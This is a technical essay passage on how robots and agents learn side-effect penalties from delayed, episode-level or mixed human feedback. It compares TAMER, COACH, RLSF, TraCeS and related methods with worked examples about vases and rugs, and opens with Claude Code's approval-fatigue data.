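Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. A later page, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent. Users gave these approvals before the agent acted, so the figures are evidence about people's attention, not about positivity bias in judging what an agent has done.

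A high approval rate does not prove inattention either, because most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic tested attention directly with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most requests with automatic classifiers. Even so, a fall this large is what one would expect if people gradually stop reading the requests.

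Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how informative such an approval is. Suppose again that one action in five is bad, and that people approve 86.4 per cent of bad actions, as in the test, and 97 per cent of good ones, roughly the rate for all requests in ordinary use. An approval then lowers the probability of harm only from 20 to about 18 per cent, while a rejection raises it to about 53 per cent. The calculation combines approval rates from two different groups of people with an invented starting probability, but it suggests that a learning algorithm should give a rare rejection much more weight than a routine approval.

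People are more critical when asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, but 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. This fits Frye and Feige's advice to ask about actions large enough for a person to understand. However, some of the rejected plans must have been rejected because of the task itself rather than a side effect, and a plan may not mention a file that the agent will later delete.

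Many users eventually stop answering approval requests one by one. Anthropic's study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may simply be adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, use of automatic approval rises from 20 per cent among new users to more than 40 per cent among those with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises over a similar range of experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that users tend to interrupt when something seems unusual.

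These experienced users behave like the second trainer, who rarely praises and mostly reacts to problems. An interruption may therefore be more informative than a routine approval. But if a user doesn't interrupt for an hour, they may have checked the work and been satisfied with it, or they may have been away from the computer.

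## Matching a late signal to the action that earned it

Even an attentive trainer who is willing to criticise presses the button late, usually by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. By then the robot has moved on, so the learning algorithm has to work out which recent action the trainer meant.

The delay matters more when the agent acts more often. In Knox and Stone's experience, a trainer can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when the agent takes several actions per second. Their Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so TAMER could attach each signal to the latest piece. Their simulated car acted about every 0.15 seconds, so a signal that came 0.6 seconds late arrived four actions after the one it was about.

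### TAMER spreads the blame

For fast tasks, TAMER uses a probability density, f, which describes how likely each length of delay is. Suppose a signal arrives now, and one of the agent's recent steps began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago. That step's share of the signal is the area under f between the two times:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

This is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step. The shares add to 1 because Knox and Stone assume that each signal is about a single step. They admit that this assumption will sometimes be wrong but expect the effect to be small, since the signal is spread over several steps. They set their densities to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that nobody reacts faster. They illustrate the method with a gamma density with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, a curve that rises quickly and then tails off. For the car, they used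 a flat density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

Suppose a robot takes a step every 0.3 seconds, and the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A "disapprove" signal arrives just as a step ends.

| Step | When it happened | Overlap with 0.2–0.8 s | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0–0.3 s ago | 0.1 s | 17% |
| Second newest | 0.3–0.6 s ago | 0.3 s | 50% |
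| Third newest | 0.6–0.9 s ago | 0.2 s | 33% |

If the robot knocked over a vase in the third most recent step and then rolled across bare floor, the knock gets a third of the blame and the harmless step after it gets half. With a step size of 0.5 and predictions that start at 0, a signal of −1 lowers the prediction for the knock by 0.17 and the prediction for the next step by 0.25, so the robot now predicts stronger disapproval for rolling away from the broken vase than for breaking it.

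### Why it takes more than one vase

A second accident can correct the mistake. Suppose the robot knocks over another vase and then turns left, and the trainer's disapproval comes after the same delay. The knock gets another third of a signal, so it now has two thirds, while rolling forward and turning left have half each. After ten vases, each followed by a different move, the knock has more than three signals of blame and each harmless move still has half of one. (These totals don't account for TAMER's corrections shrinking as its predictions improve.) Approval also helps, because praising the robot for rolling across bare floor elsewhere raises the prediction for that step again.

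A rare side effect may never happen often enough to show which action earned the disapproval. Many homes have only one vase, and few owners would let a robot break more for training. TAMER also ignores silence, so a trainer who comments only on damage never teaches it which steps were harmless. Repetition doesn't help if the robot always backs away after a collision, because every disapproval then fits the explanation that knocking the vase and backing away are equally bad. To rule that out, the trainer has to approve of backing away in some other situation.

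Deep TAMER can spread the blame further. Warnell and colleagues compare the signal, h, with each step's prediction separately and use the step's share only as a weight, so each step contributes

c · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

to the total error. If a step has only ever received −1, this error is smallest when the prediction is −1, however small c is. Deep TAMER also stores its signals and learns from them repeatedly. One disapproval could therefore pull the predictions for all three steps towards −1, although two of them were harmless. The weights matter only when a step has received conflicting signals. If rolling forward has one −1 and nine +1s, all with equal weight, the best prediction is +0.8.

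### COACH looks back a fixed distance

COACH assumes that every signal is late by the same number of steps, d. It applies the signal to the action taken d steps ago and, through the eligibility trace, e, to the actions before that. At each step the algorithm updates the trace and then the policy:

e ← λe + ∇θ π(a | s) / π(a | s), with s and a from d steps ago

Δθ = α · f · e

In these two lines, f is the trainer's signal, as in COACH's basic update. An action taken k steps before the delayed one has weight λᵏ.

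MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set the delay d to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, and the decay λ to 0.95 for ordinary signals of +1 and −1. The latest six actions get no weight, the one before them gets full weight, and the weight halves with about every half second before that. An action from 0.5 seconds ago gets a weight of 0.63, and one from 0.8 seconds ago gets 0.40. If the trainer takes longer than 0.2 seconds to react to an accident, some harmless actions that followed it get more blame than the accident itself.

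The trainer could also give a stronger reward of +4, which used a second trace with λ = 0.9999. That trace took almost four minutes to halve, so one press could reinforce a long sequence of behaviour. The controller had no matching button for disapproval.

In Deep COACH, Arumugam and colleagues found that a delay of one step, just over a second, suited their game and their trainers. They set λ to 0.35, so the step before the delayed one gets 35 per cent of its weight and the one before that gets 12 per cent. They also slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainers time to react. A robot can also move slowly, but that doesn't slow the fall of a vase it knocks over.

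### When the assumed delay is wrong

The table below compares three settings on a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds. It gives the share of one disapproval that is credited to the harmful step, calculated from the update rules.

| Trainer's actual delay | TAMER, flat density 0.2–0.8 s | TAMER, flat density 0.2–4 s | COACH, d = 6, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 5.5% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
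| 2 s | 0 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

With TAMER, a harmful step outside the density gets no blame. A wider density is more likely to include it but also includes more harmless steps. If COACH's delay d is too short, the harmful action is still in the trace, though with less weight. If d is too long, the trace covers only steps before the accident, so all the blame falls on what led up to it.

Warnell and colleagues compared two densities with people training an agent to bowl. Nine trainers used a flat density that reached back 4 seconds, and eight used Knox and Stone's gamma density. The flat density gave better results, probably because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell. Their signals usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The flat density assigns just over half of a signal to that interval, while the gamma density assigns only about 1 per cent.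 The comparison was small and used one game, but the explanation fits the measured delays.

For the robot with 0.3-second steps, the wide density would spread each disapproval over 14 steps, and the step involving the vase would get only 8 per cent of it. Arumugam and colleagues met a related problem when they trained Deep TAMER in Minecraft with a density from 0.2 to 2 seconds. Successive signals overlapped, so the same signals affected both left and right turns, and the agent got stuck alternating between the two.

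The density doesn't have to be exact. Arakawa and colleagues simulated a trainer whose feedback was on time with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. Their algorithm assumed that all three were equally likely and still learned well. Algorithms that treated late signals as immediate could do worse with feedback than without it. A designer who is unsure of the delay should therefore use a rough estimate rather than assume there is none.

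### Accidents lead to later, earlier and repeated signals

These delays come from tasks in which the trainer knew what to watch, such as the falling piece in Tetris. Someone watching for side effects doesn't know where the next one will be, and some, such as a streak on a patterned rug, are harder to spot than a crash. Knox and Stone reproduce data from a study by Hockley in which people responded more slowly when they had to search a more complex display. Arakawa and colleagues say the delay also depends on how well the person is concentrating.

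The trainer may also want to check the damage before responding. The bowling trainers waited for the pins, although the result appeared on screen by itself. Someone who sees a vase topple may wait to see whether it breaks, or walk over to look. If that takes ten seconds, every setting in the table would give the knock at most a negligible share of the disapproval.

A trainer can also be early. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain and colleagues, 2024), one person played three Atari games while saying only "yes" and "no". The player sometimes reacted to what had just happened and sometimes anticipated what was about to happen, so the researchers counted events up to half a second before or after each word. TAMER and COACH apply feedback only to earlier actions, so if a trainer shouts "no" as the box approaches the vase, the penalty falls entirely on the approach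 and not on the knock that follows.

Finally, an upset trainer may press the button more than once to emphasise the accident. In the example with 0.3-second steps, suppose a second "disapprove" comes two steps after the first. The knock to the vase is by then too far back to receive any of the second signal's blame, which all falls on later steps. Over both signals, the knock gets a third of a signal's blame, while each of the next three steps, all harmless, gets half.

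One version of TAMER adds up every signal's share for a given step and uses the sum as a single label. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes TAMER's credit assignment as handling both delay and multiple signals for one step. Summing works for a quick double press, but in the example the shares for each step add up to the same totals as before. Deep COACH has a different problem because each signal ends a window of up to ten steps and the next window starts empty. If the first window included the accident, the second press can affect only what the robot did afterwards.

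A designer could treat all disapprovals within a few seconds as one signal, timed at the first. This would merge two accidents that happened close together, but those are probably less common than repeated presses for one accident.

### Voices, faces and brain signals

A trainer whose hands are full can still give feedback by voice. Knierim and colleagues also ran a study with 28 people in pairs. One person in each pair taught a simulated robot by saying "yes" or "no", while the other secretly controlled it. The robot moved every 1.25 seconds. In 13 of the 14 pairs, the teacher's "no" was significantly louder than their "yes". The researchers later trained TAMER on recordings from four of the teachers. For three of the four, TAMER made significantly better choices when it used tone of voice as well as the words.

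But loudness doesn't show which action the person meant, and a spoken word lasts long enough to make its timing ambiguous. In the Atari games, the words lasted between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds on average. For a robot with 0.3-second steps, timing a "no" from its end instead of its start would shift the blame at least two steps later. Facial expressions may be even harder to time, because a frown can last for several steps and a camera could record it as a series of disapprovals.

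Brain signals are more precisely timed. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, the brain's response to an error has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. That would narrow the possible causes to about two of the robot's steps. But the trainer has to wear electrodes, software can misread the signal, and the response can't begin until the trainer notices something wrong.

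The same review notes that the best delay density is still unclear and that researchers have hardly explored the question. For side effects, a designer could measure each trainer's delay directly by staging a few harmless accidents, such as dropping a plastic cup at a recorded moment. This should give a better estimate than a standard reaction-time test because it includes the time the trainer takes to notice the accident and check for damage. The accidents have to be a surprise, because a trainer who expects the cup to fall will react faster.

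## Finding the responsible step when a whole episode is rejected

When a trainer reviews a recording, there is no reaction delay to correct for, but the trainer may give only one verdict on the whole run. If the robot makes 500 moves and the trainer rejects the run because of a stain, the agent has to work out which moves were responsible. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, identify this as a multiple instance learning problem, in which labels are given to bags of items rather than to individual items. Here the bag is the run and the items are its steps.

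In nearly all experiments on this problem, a program computed the labels from a cost function the researchers already knew. Most also tested safety limits, such as a maximum speed or a boundary, rather than household side effects such as stained rugs. The experiments are evidence of what an algorithm can recover from correct verdicts, but only indirect evidence about household side effects.

### RLSF gives every step its segment's label

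Chirra and colleagues call their method RLSF, for Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback. Between rounds of training, the trainer watches a whole run, which a program then cuts into segments of k steps. The trainer rejects a segment if any step in it was unsafe. The segment length k can range from one step to the entire run.

Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so

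P(segment is safe) = p(s₁, a₁) · p(s₂, a₂) · … · p(sₖ, aₖ)

and the probability of a rejection is 1 minus this product. The standard way to learn p is to choose the values that make the trainer's actual labels as probable as possible.

Multiplying per-step safety probabilities fails on long segments. Suppose an untrained model gives every step a 50 per cent chance of being safe. The product over 500 steps is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so the model already predicts a rejection with near certainty, and a "disapprove" label barely changes it. If the model instead gives every step a probability very close to 1, the same label produces an enormous correction. When Chirra and colleagues tried this approach on whole runs, the corrections started large and then quickly vanished or exploded.

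The substitute loss replaces the term for rejected segments, 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ, with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). This changes "at least one step was unsafe" to "every step was unsafe". The problem then becomes ordinary classification, in which each step gets its segment's label and the algorithm learns from each step separately. The new loss is never smaller than the old one, so reducing it also lowers an upper bound on the old one.

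If g is the number of times a step occurred in accepted segments and b the number of times it occurred in rejected ones, the best estimate under the new loss is

p(s, a) = g / (g + b)

RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if this is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

### A harmless corridor

Suppose a corridor leads to two rooms, one with a bare floor and one with a rug, and the trainer gives one verdict per run. The robot passes through one corridor cell in 20 runs. In 8 runs it then enters the bare room, and the trainer accepts the run. In the other 12 it crosses the rug, and the trainer rejects the run. The cell's estimate is 8 / (8 + 12) = 0.4, so RLSF marks it as unsafe, although nothing bad happened there. The rug's estimate is 0, which is correct.

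The original likelihood would have avoided this mistake. If p is 1 for the corridor and 0 for the rug, the model predicts all 20 labels perfectly, and any lower value for the corridor makes the 8 acceptances less likely. The substitute treats each step separately, so rejections lower p for the corridor even when a low p for the rug already explains them.

RLSF can mark a harmless step as unsafe if most runs share it. Every run passes through the starting cell, so if the trainer rejects more than half of all runs, RLSF marks that cell as unsafe. With a limit of 0, the constrained problem then has no solution. Chirra and colleagues found an extreme case in simulated driving, where an untrained policy was so dangerous that a trainer would have had to reject every long segment, so they switched to labelling single steps.

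Four more accepted runs would raise the corridor's estimate to 12/24 and clear it of blame, but a robot that avoids the corridor doesn't produce those runs. When Chirra and colleagues kept only about two rounds of labels, their agents became too cautious. They suspect that both this feedback loop and the loss of older labels contributed.

### When the errors are on the cautious side

If the trainer's labels are correct, an unsafe step never appears in an accepted segment, so its g and its estimate are both 0 and RLSF always marks it as unsafe. The only possible mistake is therefore to mark a safe step as unsafe. This means a policy's total estimated cost is at least as high as its true cost, so keeping the estimated cost under the limit keeps the true cost under it too.

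The proof assumes that every state has been labelled, so its guarantee is weakest in unlabelled states, where a side effect would come as a surprise. For a bedroom that appears in no labelled run, g and b are both 0 and the formula gives 0/0. In practice, a neural network estimates the missing value from similar states. If the bedroom rug has features close to those of bare floor, the network will probably make the dangerous error of marking it as safe.

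The trainer can miss the stain in some runs without changing the rug's penalty. If the trainer notices the stain in most of the runs that cross the rug, g is smaller than b and the penalty stays at 1. If the trainer misses it in more than half of them, and has no other reason to reject those runs, the penalty drops to 0.

Caution also reduces performance. Chirra and colleagues tried to recover some of the loss by adding a constant to the cost limit. This improved results in a task where the estimates were especially pessimistic, but nobody knows in advance how large the constant can be before the guarantee fails.

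### Showing the trainer only new situations

RLSF reduces the trainer's work by novelty sampling. The program groups similar states and treats a state as novel if its group has not yet appeared in a labelled run. The trainer sees a run only if it contains at least a set number of novel states. As the policy converges, fewer runs qualify, so labelling requests decline without a preset schedule.

On one task, novelty sampling did better with queries about roughly 1,950 runs than two other methods did with a limit of 2,000 each. One of them chose runs at random, and the other chose the runs whose steps the model was least sure about.

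Novelty sampling also helps satisfy the assumption that every state has a label, because it sends the trainer runs that reach unjudged states. It can only cover states the agent visits in training. It ignores actions, because including them made results worse. If the robot has often crossed a cell of the rug without a box and now pushes one across it, the run counts as novel only if the state records the box.

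### How many labels RLSF needed

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 14 simulated tasks. Each label covered a whole run in seven of them, but the trainer had to label every step in the other seven, partly because the agent touched small obstacles so briefly that a label for the whole run did little to identify the cause.

| Tasks | Each label covers | Runs shown | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
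| Seven with limits on position or speed | a whole run of 500 or 1,000 steps | 647 to 4,170 | 647 to 4,170 |
| Four with obstacles | one step | 3,368 to 7,892 | 3.4 to 7.9 million |
| Three driving tasks | one step | 2,912 to 6,242 | up to about 620,000 |

A script gave all these labels. At half a minute per run, a person could judge 4,170 runs in about 35 hours, but no person could label millions of steps. The method is therefore furthest from practical use with people on the obstacle tasks, which most closely resemble a robot knocking things over.

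RLSF did well with whole-run labels. In one task, a simulated robot earns reward by driving round a circle, part of which lies outside the permitted strip. RLSF's agent was outside the strip for 1.9 per cent of the steps. Two methods that learn to imitate acceptable runs and avoid unacceptable ones were outside it for 11 and 35 per cent, even though they had a label for every run. An agent that knew the true cost function was outside it for 0.4 per cent in its best training run.

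Chirra and colleagues also used the cost they had learned with a simple wheeled robot to train a four-legged one on the same circle, without new labels. The four-legged robot broke the limit in 0.18 per cent of steps, compared with 0.63 per cent when trained on the true cost, but it earned less reward.

### Why shorter segments help

Recent theory supports the use of shorter segments when the labels are yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, analyse an agent whose runs have H steps, divided into m segments. In both, the bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor

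exp(H · r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.1, the factor is about 148 for one verdict per run and 2.7 for five. The bound of Liu and colleagues also grows with the square root of m, so in total it falls by a factor of about 24.

An extreme case shows the cause. If a long segment's total is so high or so low that the trainer nearly always gives the same answer, each answer provides almost no information. The driving agent whose every segment deserved rejection had this problem. If the trainer instead reports a total score for each segment, the number of segments hardly matters. Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each run, and in their analysis segments of equal length gave the best bound.

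In these models, good steps can make up for bad ones within a segment, and the label is partly random. But an RLSF trainer rejects a segment for a single bad step. So the theory gives a reason to expect shorter segments to help with side effects, but not an estimate of how much.

### TraCeS tracks the chance that nothing has gone wrong yet

An RLSF trainer must reject a segment if any step in it is unsafe, but many people would accept one smudge and object to three. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) instead assumes that a run is acceptable until its total harm passes some limit. The algorithm is given neither the harm of each step nor the limit. *TraCeS* also assumes that once a run passes the limit, nothing the robot does later can make it acceptable again.

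TraCeS estimates the probability that no violation has happened up to step t, which I'll write as Pₜ in what follows, and splits it into one factor per step:

Pₜ = g₀ · g₁ · … · gₜ, where gₜ = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁

A factor near 1 means that the step hardly changed the outlook. A factor near 0 means that it probably ruined the run. The penalty for the step is the negative logarithm,

ĉₜ = −log gₜ

which turns the product into a sum. Suppose the trainer tolerates one push over the rug but usually not two:

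| Moment | Chance of no violation so far | Factor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the bare floor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| After the first push on the rug | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| After the second push | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| After the third push | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The penalties add up to 1.31, which is −log 0.27. The second push gets most of the penalty because it probably took the run over the limit. The third push adds just as much dirt but gets a very small penalty, because the run was probably over the limit already. This is a weakness for side effects, since a robot that has gone over the limit has little reason to avoid further damage. Low and colleagues describe the penalties as useful substitutes for the true costs, not a recovery of them.

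TraCeS learns the factors using the product likelihood that RLSF abandoned. A recurrent neural network, which carries a short summary of the run from step to step, produces each factor. No factor can exceed 1, so if the corridor lowered the probability, the bare room could not raise it again. The 8 accepted runs therefore push the corridor's factor towards 1, and the rejections are attributed to the rug instead. For numerical stability, the algorithm keeps the logarithm of every factor from falling below −7. In most of the experiments, it also had labels partway through each run, which narrow down where the responsible step could be.

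### From a probability to an ordinary constrained problem

The user chooses the share of runs that should be acceptable, say κ = 0.9. The average of the product g₀g₁…g_T over the policy's runs should then be at least κ. Standard algorithms need a limit on a sum, however, and this is an average of products. Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, provides the link:

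log E[ g₀g₁…g_T ] ≥ E[ log g₀ + log g₁ + … + log g_T ]

If the right-hand side is at least log κ, so is the left. Changing the signs gives

E[ ĉ₀ + ĉ₁ + … + ĉ_T ] ≤ −log κ

This has the same form as the constrained problem for the box and the rug, with a limit of −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

The substitute is stricter than the original requirement. Suppose 95 per cent of runs are certainly acceptable, and each of the other 5 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of being acceptable. About 95 per cent of runs are then acceptable overall, well above the target. But each bad run has a total penalty of −log 0.01, or 4.6, so the average penalty over all runs is 0.23 and the policy fails the test. To pass, it would have to cut the bad runs to about 2.3 per cent. As with RLSF, the error is on the cautious side, provided the estimated probabilities are right.

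### How TraCeS compares with RLSF

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, using a program to label a run acceptable if its true cost was at most 25. They compared it with RLSF on eight of the tasks and gave RLSF the limit. They also compared it with a simple baseline that estimates the limit and a cost for each step without using earlier steps. Each entry below gives the average reward, the average true cost and the number of labelled runs.

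| Task | TraCeS | RLSF | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 43.2 / 16.2 / 5,830 | 41.9 / 1.6 / 3,244 | 40.2 / 25.3 / 12,000 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.1 / 19.8 / 5,465 | 39.9 / 2.6 / 3,422 | 40.2 / 22.7 / 12,000 |
| CarCircle1 | 17.4 / 11.3 / 4,005 | 14.3 / 33.8 / 7,479 | 18.0 / 28.2 / 12,000 |
| CarCircle2 | 15.2 / 11.9 / 4,341 | 13.7 / 20.2 / 7,601 | 15.3 / 44.0 / 12,000 |
| Ant | 2,885 / 19.5 / 4,657 | 2,221 / 5.8 / 9,036 | 3,097 / 20.3 / 6,000 |
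| HalfCheetah | 2,373 / 22.4 / 2,749 | 2,469 / 0.5 / 4,349 | 2,624 / 99.7 / 6,000 |
| Hopper | 1,611 / 17.1 / 2,993 | 1,578 / 20.4 / 6,690 | 1,620 / 284.2 / 6,000 |
| Walker2d | 2,211 / 24.1 / 5,735 | 2,798 / 0.3 / 15,227 | 2,491 / 16.7 / 6,000 |

TraCeS stayed under the limit on average in all 12 tasks, while the baseline exceeded it in seven. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six of the eight tasks they shared and needed fewer labelled runs in six. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF earned more reward and caused almost no violations, but used more labels. On Ant and Walker2d, the baseline stayed within the limit and earned more reward than TraCeS.

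The benchmark counts a cost of 0.3 and a cost of 24.1 as equally successful, but the difference would matter to someone whose rug could be damaged. By that person's standard, RLSF looks better than its rewards suggest, because its average cost was lower in five of the eight tasks.

The comparison isn't quite fair to RLSF either. RLSF's labels followed the rule used for TraCeS, which accepts a segment as long as the total cost so far is within the limit. Harmful steps early in a run therefore counted as safe, and harmless steps after the total exceeded the limit counted as unsafe. RLSF's guarantee doesn't cover such labels.

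The label counts are also easy to misread, because each labelled run carried a verdict every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks. A 1,000-step run therefore had 50 verdicts. A person wouldn't have to enter each one separately, because a violation is permanent and they would only have to mark the first checkpoint after it. The counts also leave out the recorded runs that the researchers used to train both methods beforehand.

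Given 5,000 runs, each labelled with a single verdict at the end, TraCeS stayed within the cost limit on two of four tasks. It went slightly over on a third, and on HalfCheetah its average cost was 50.8, twice the limit. Wrong labels also worsened the results. With only 1,000 labelled runs and a fifth of the labels wrong, the average cost exceeded the limit on three of four tasks, and on Hopper it did so even with 5 per cent wrong.

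### One test with a human trainer

Low and colleagues also ran a small study with a human annotator. The simulated HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, had to stay upright for 150 steps, and the annotator rejected every run in which it fell. The agents learned only from these verdicts, without any task reward. In each of three repetitions, each method had 100 labelled runs, and the annotator then judged ten new runs without knowing which method had produced them.

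The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs with TraCeS (66.7 per cent), 15 with RLSF (50.0 per cent) and 10 with the baseline (33.3 per cent). With so few runs, and results that varied a good deal between repetitions, the gap between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be chance. The study shows that an agent can learn something from 100 human verdicts. But a fall is hard to miss, and staying upright was the whole task, so nobody had to spot a side effect while the robot was doing something else.

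### Spreading a stop signal backwards

Sometimes the trainer stops the run at the moment of damage, which shows when the harm happened but not which decision led to it. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) spread the cost over earlier steps. They train a network to predict, from the steps so far, whether the run will end in a stop. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end makes the costs add up to 1 for a stopped run and 0 for a safe one.

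In the corridor, a perfect predictor would give a 60 per cent chance of a stop. The corridor then gets a penalty of 0.6, entering the rug adds 0.4, and turning into the bare room adds −0.6. The totals are right, and Gelo and colleagues prove that the best policy under the limit is unchanged. But the individual penalties are a poor record of side effects, because the corridor's is larger than the rug's and the 60 per cent reflects only where the robot used to go. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies risky situations, not the actions that cause the harm.

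The early warning helps an agent that has no model of its surroundings and would otherwise learn only from the final step. In simulated motorway driving and a robot-arm task, where an automatic monitor gave the stop signals, it cut violations to about a fifth. A planner that knows where the corridor leads needs the warning less, because it can work back from a penalty on the rug by itself.

### When no single step is responsible

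In the heated server room, one warm time step was harmless but four in a row were severe, so it is a mistake to look for a single responsible step. A penalty function c(s, a) cannot express the harm unless the state includes some memory of earlier steps.

The policy needs that memory as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024), a forerunner of TraCeS, trained a recurrent network on labelled runs and gave the policy the network's summary of the past. One of the limits applied to a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps. A policy without the summary did worse on three of the tasks but reasonably well on most, probably because the present state often contains some information about the past. A script labelled about 400,000 runs per task.

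Early and colleagues add that a trainer's own memory of earlier events may affect the scores. Someone who has just watched the robot break a vase may judge the next scratch more harshly. A recurrent model can learn this pattern too, but it can't distinguish a more harmful scratch from a trainer who is still annoyed. Their experiments used computed scores, so they didn't test how real moods affect scoring.

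These networks need many runs, and their summaries are hard to interpret. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, use a much smaller memory. A finite state controller has a handful of nodes and is always in one of them. In their driving example, a car may splash through the odd puddle but not through many, and the nodes can keep a rough count. The method has three steps:

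1. The trainer labels each complete run as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.
2. The agent learns how the controller moves between nodes and which label it predicts at the end. Nobody can observe the nodes, so the algorithm alternates between estimating which nodes each run passed through and adjusting the probabilities to fit.
3. The agent plans over pairs of controller node and state, keeping each kind of side effect under its own limit and the loss in task performance within the slack.

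In their version of the box-and-rug task, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counts as a mild side effect and dirtying more as a severe one. With 75 labelled runs, an eight-node controller predicted the right category for 91 per cent of new runs, and a four-node controller did so for 67 per cent. The driving task needed 300 labelled runs and a seven-node controller to reach 89 per cent. Fixed rules assigned the categories, so the labels had none of a human trainer's mistakes, but both tasks do concern side effects.

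With a slack of 20 per cent, the planner avoided all side effects in 10,000 simulated runs of the box task, but at 15 per cent it found no solution. An earlier method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, trained on approval labels, still caused a severe side effect in about 95 per cent of runs. This is weak evidence about approval labels, because the earlier method failed almost as often when Srivastava and colleagues gave it a perfect model of the side effects. It failed because it divides the slack among the states, whereas the new planner can use the whole slack in one place. With a slack of 5 and γ = 0.99, the earlier method gives each state only 0.05, so the robot can never wrap the box in a protective sheet, which requires a slack of 5.

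The box task also didn't need much memory. The planner had to avoid even mild side effects, so it could succeed by never pushing an unwrapped box onto the rug. Counting would matter if the owner accepted a little dirt.

The controller can learn from a small number of labelled runs only because the designer gives it a short list of features instead of raw states, such as whether there is a puddle, whether pedestrians are near and whether the car is going fast. If the rug is missing from this list, as it was from the reward, no number of rejected runs will teach the controller that the rug matters.

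## Separating judgements of the task from judgements of side effects

Even when the agent has traced a "disapprove" to the right step, a single button doesn't show whether the trainer objected to the stain or to the robot's speed, so the agent can't tell how much of the signal belongs in the penalty function.

### One signal, two opinions

Suppose the trainer's label for taking action a in state s is

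h(s, a) = q(s, a) − w · c(s, a) + ε

where q is how well the action serves the task, c is the cost of its side effect, w is the weight the trainer gives to side effects, and ε is random noise. When the robot makes a fast push over the rug, the trainer may value the speed at +2 and the stain at −2. The two cancel, so the trainer stays silent, just as they would after a push that was neither fast nor harmful.

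More labels average out the noise, but they can't separate q from c. Adding any function g(s, a) to q and g/w to c leaves every label the same, so the labels can identify only the difference q − w·c.

Limits on the values help a little. Suppose q always lies between −1 and +1, and c is never negative. A label of −1 then fits any value of w·c from 0 to 2, because the trainer may have been judging only the task. A label of 0 fits any value from 0 to 1. Only a label of +1 determines w·c exactly, because it requires w·c to be 0. Disapproval is supposed to reveal side effects, but it gives the least information about their size.

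The ambiguity does little harm to an agent that follows the combined signal, as TAMER does, but it matters when the agent already has a task reward. Suppose the route over the rug takes ten moves, the detour takes thirteen, and the trainer would accept up to four extra moves to avoid the stain. The trainer then prefers the detour by one move. If the labels express that overall preference and the designer adds them to a task reward of −1 per move, the three extra moves count twice. The detour's total reward is then two lower than that of the route over the rug, so the robot crosses the rug.

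### Asking two questions

The obvious remedy is to give the trainer two buttons, one for poor work and one for damage, or to tell them to disapprove only of damage, not slowness. Either approach works if people can make the two judgements separately. The best evidence that they can comes from research on language models.

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the models' responses. An annotator usually compares two responses and picks the better one overall. This choice is hard when someone asks how to commit a crime and the more complete answer is also the more dangerous. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split the overall judgement into separate ones. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses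 once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

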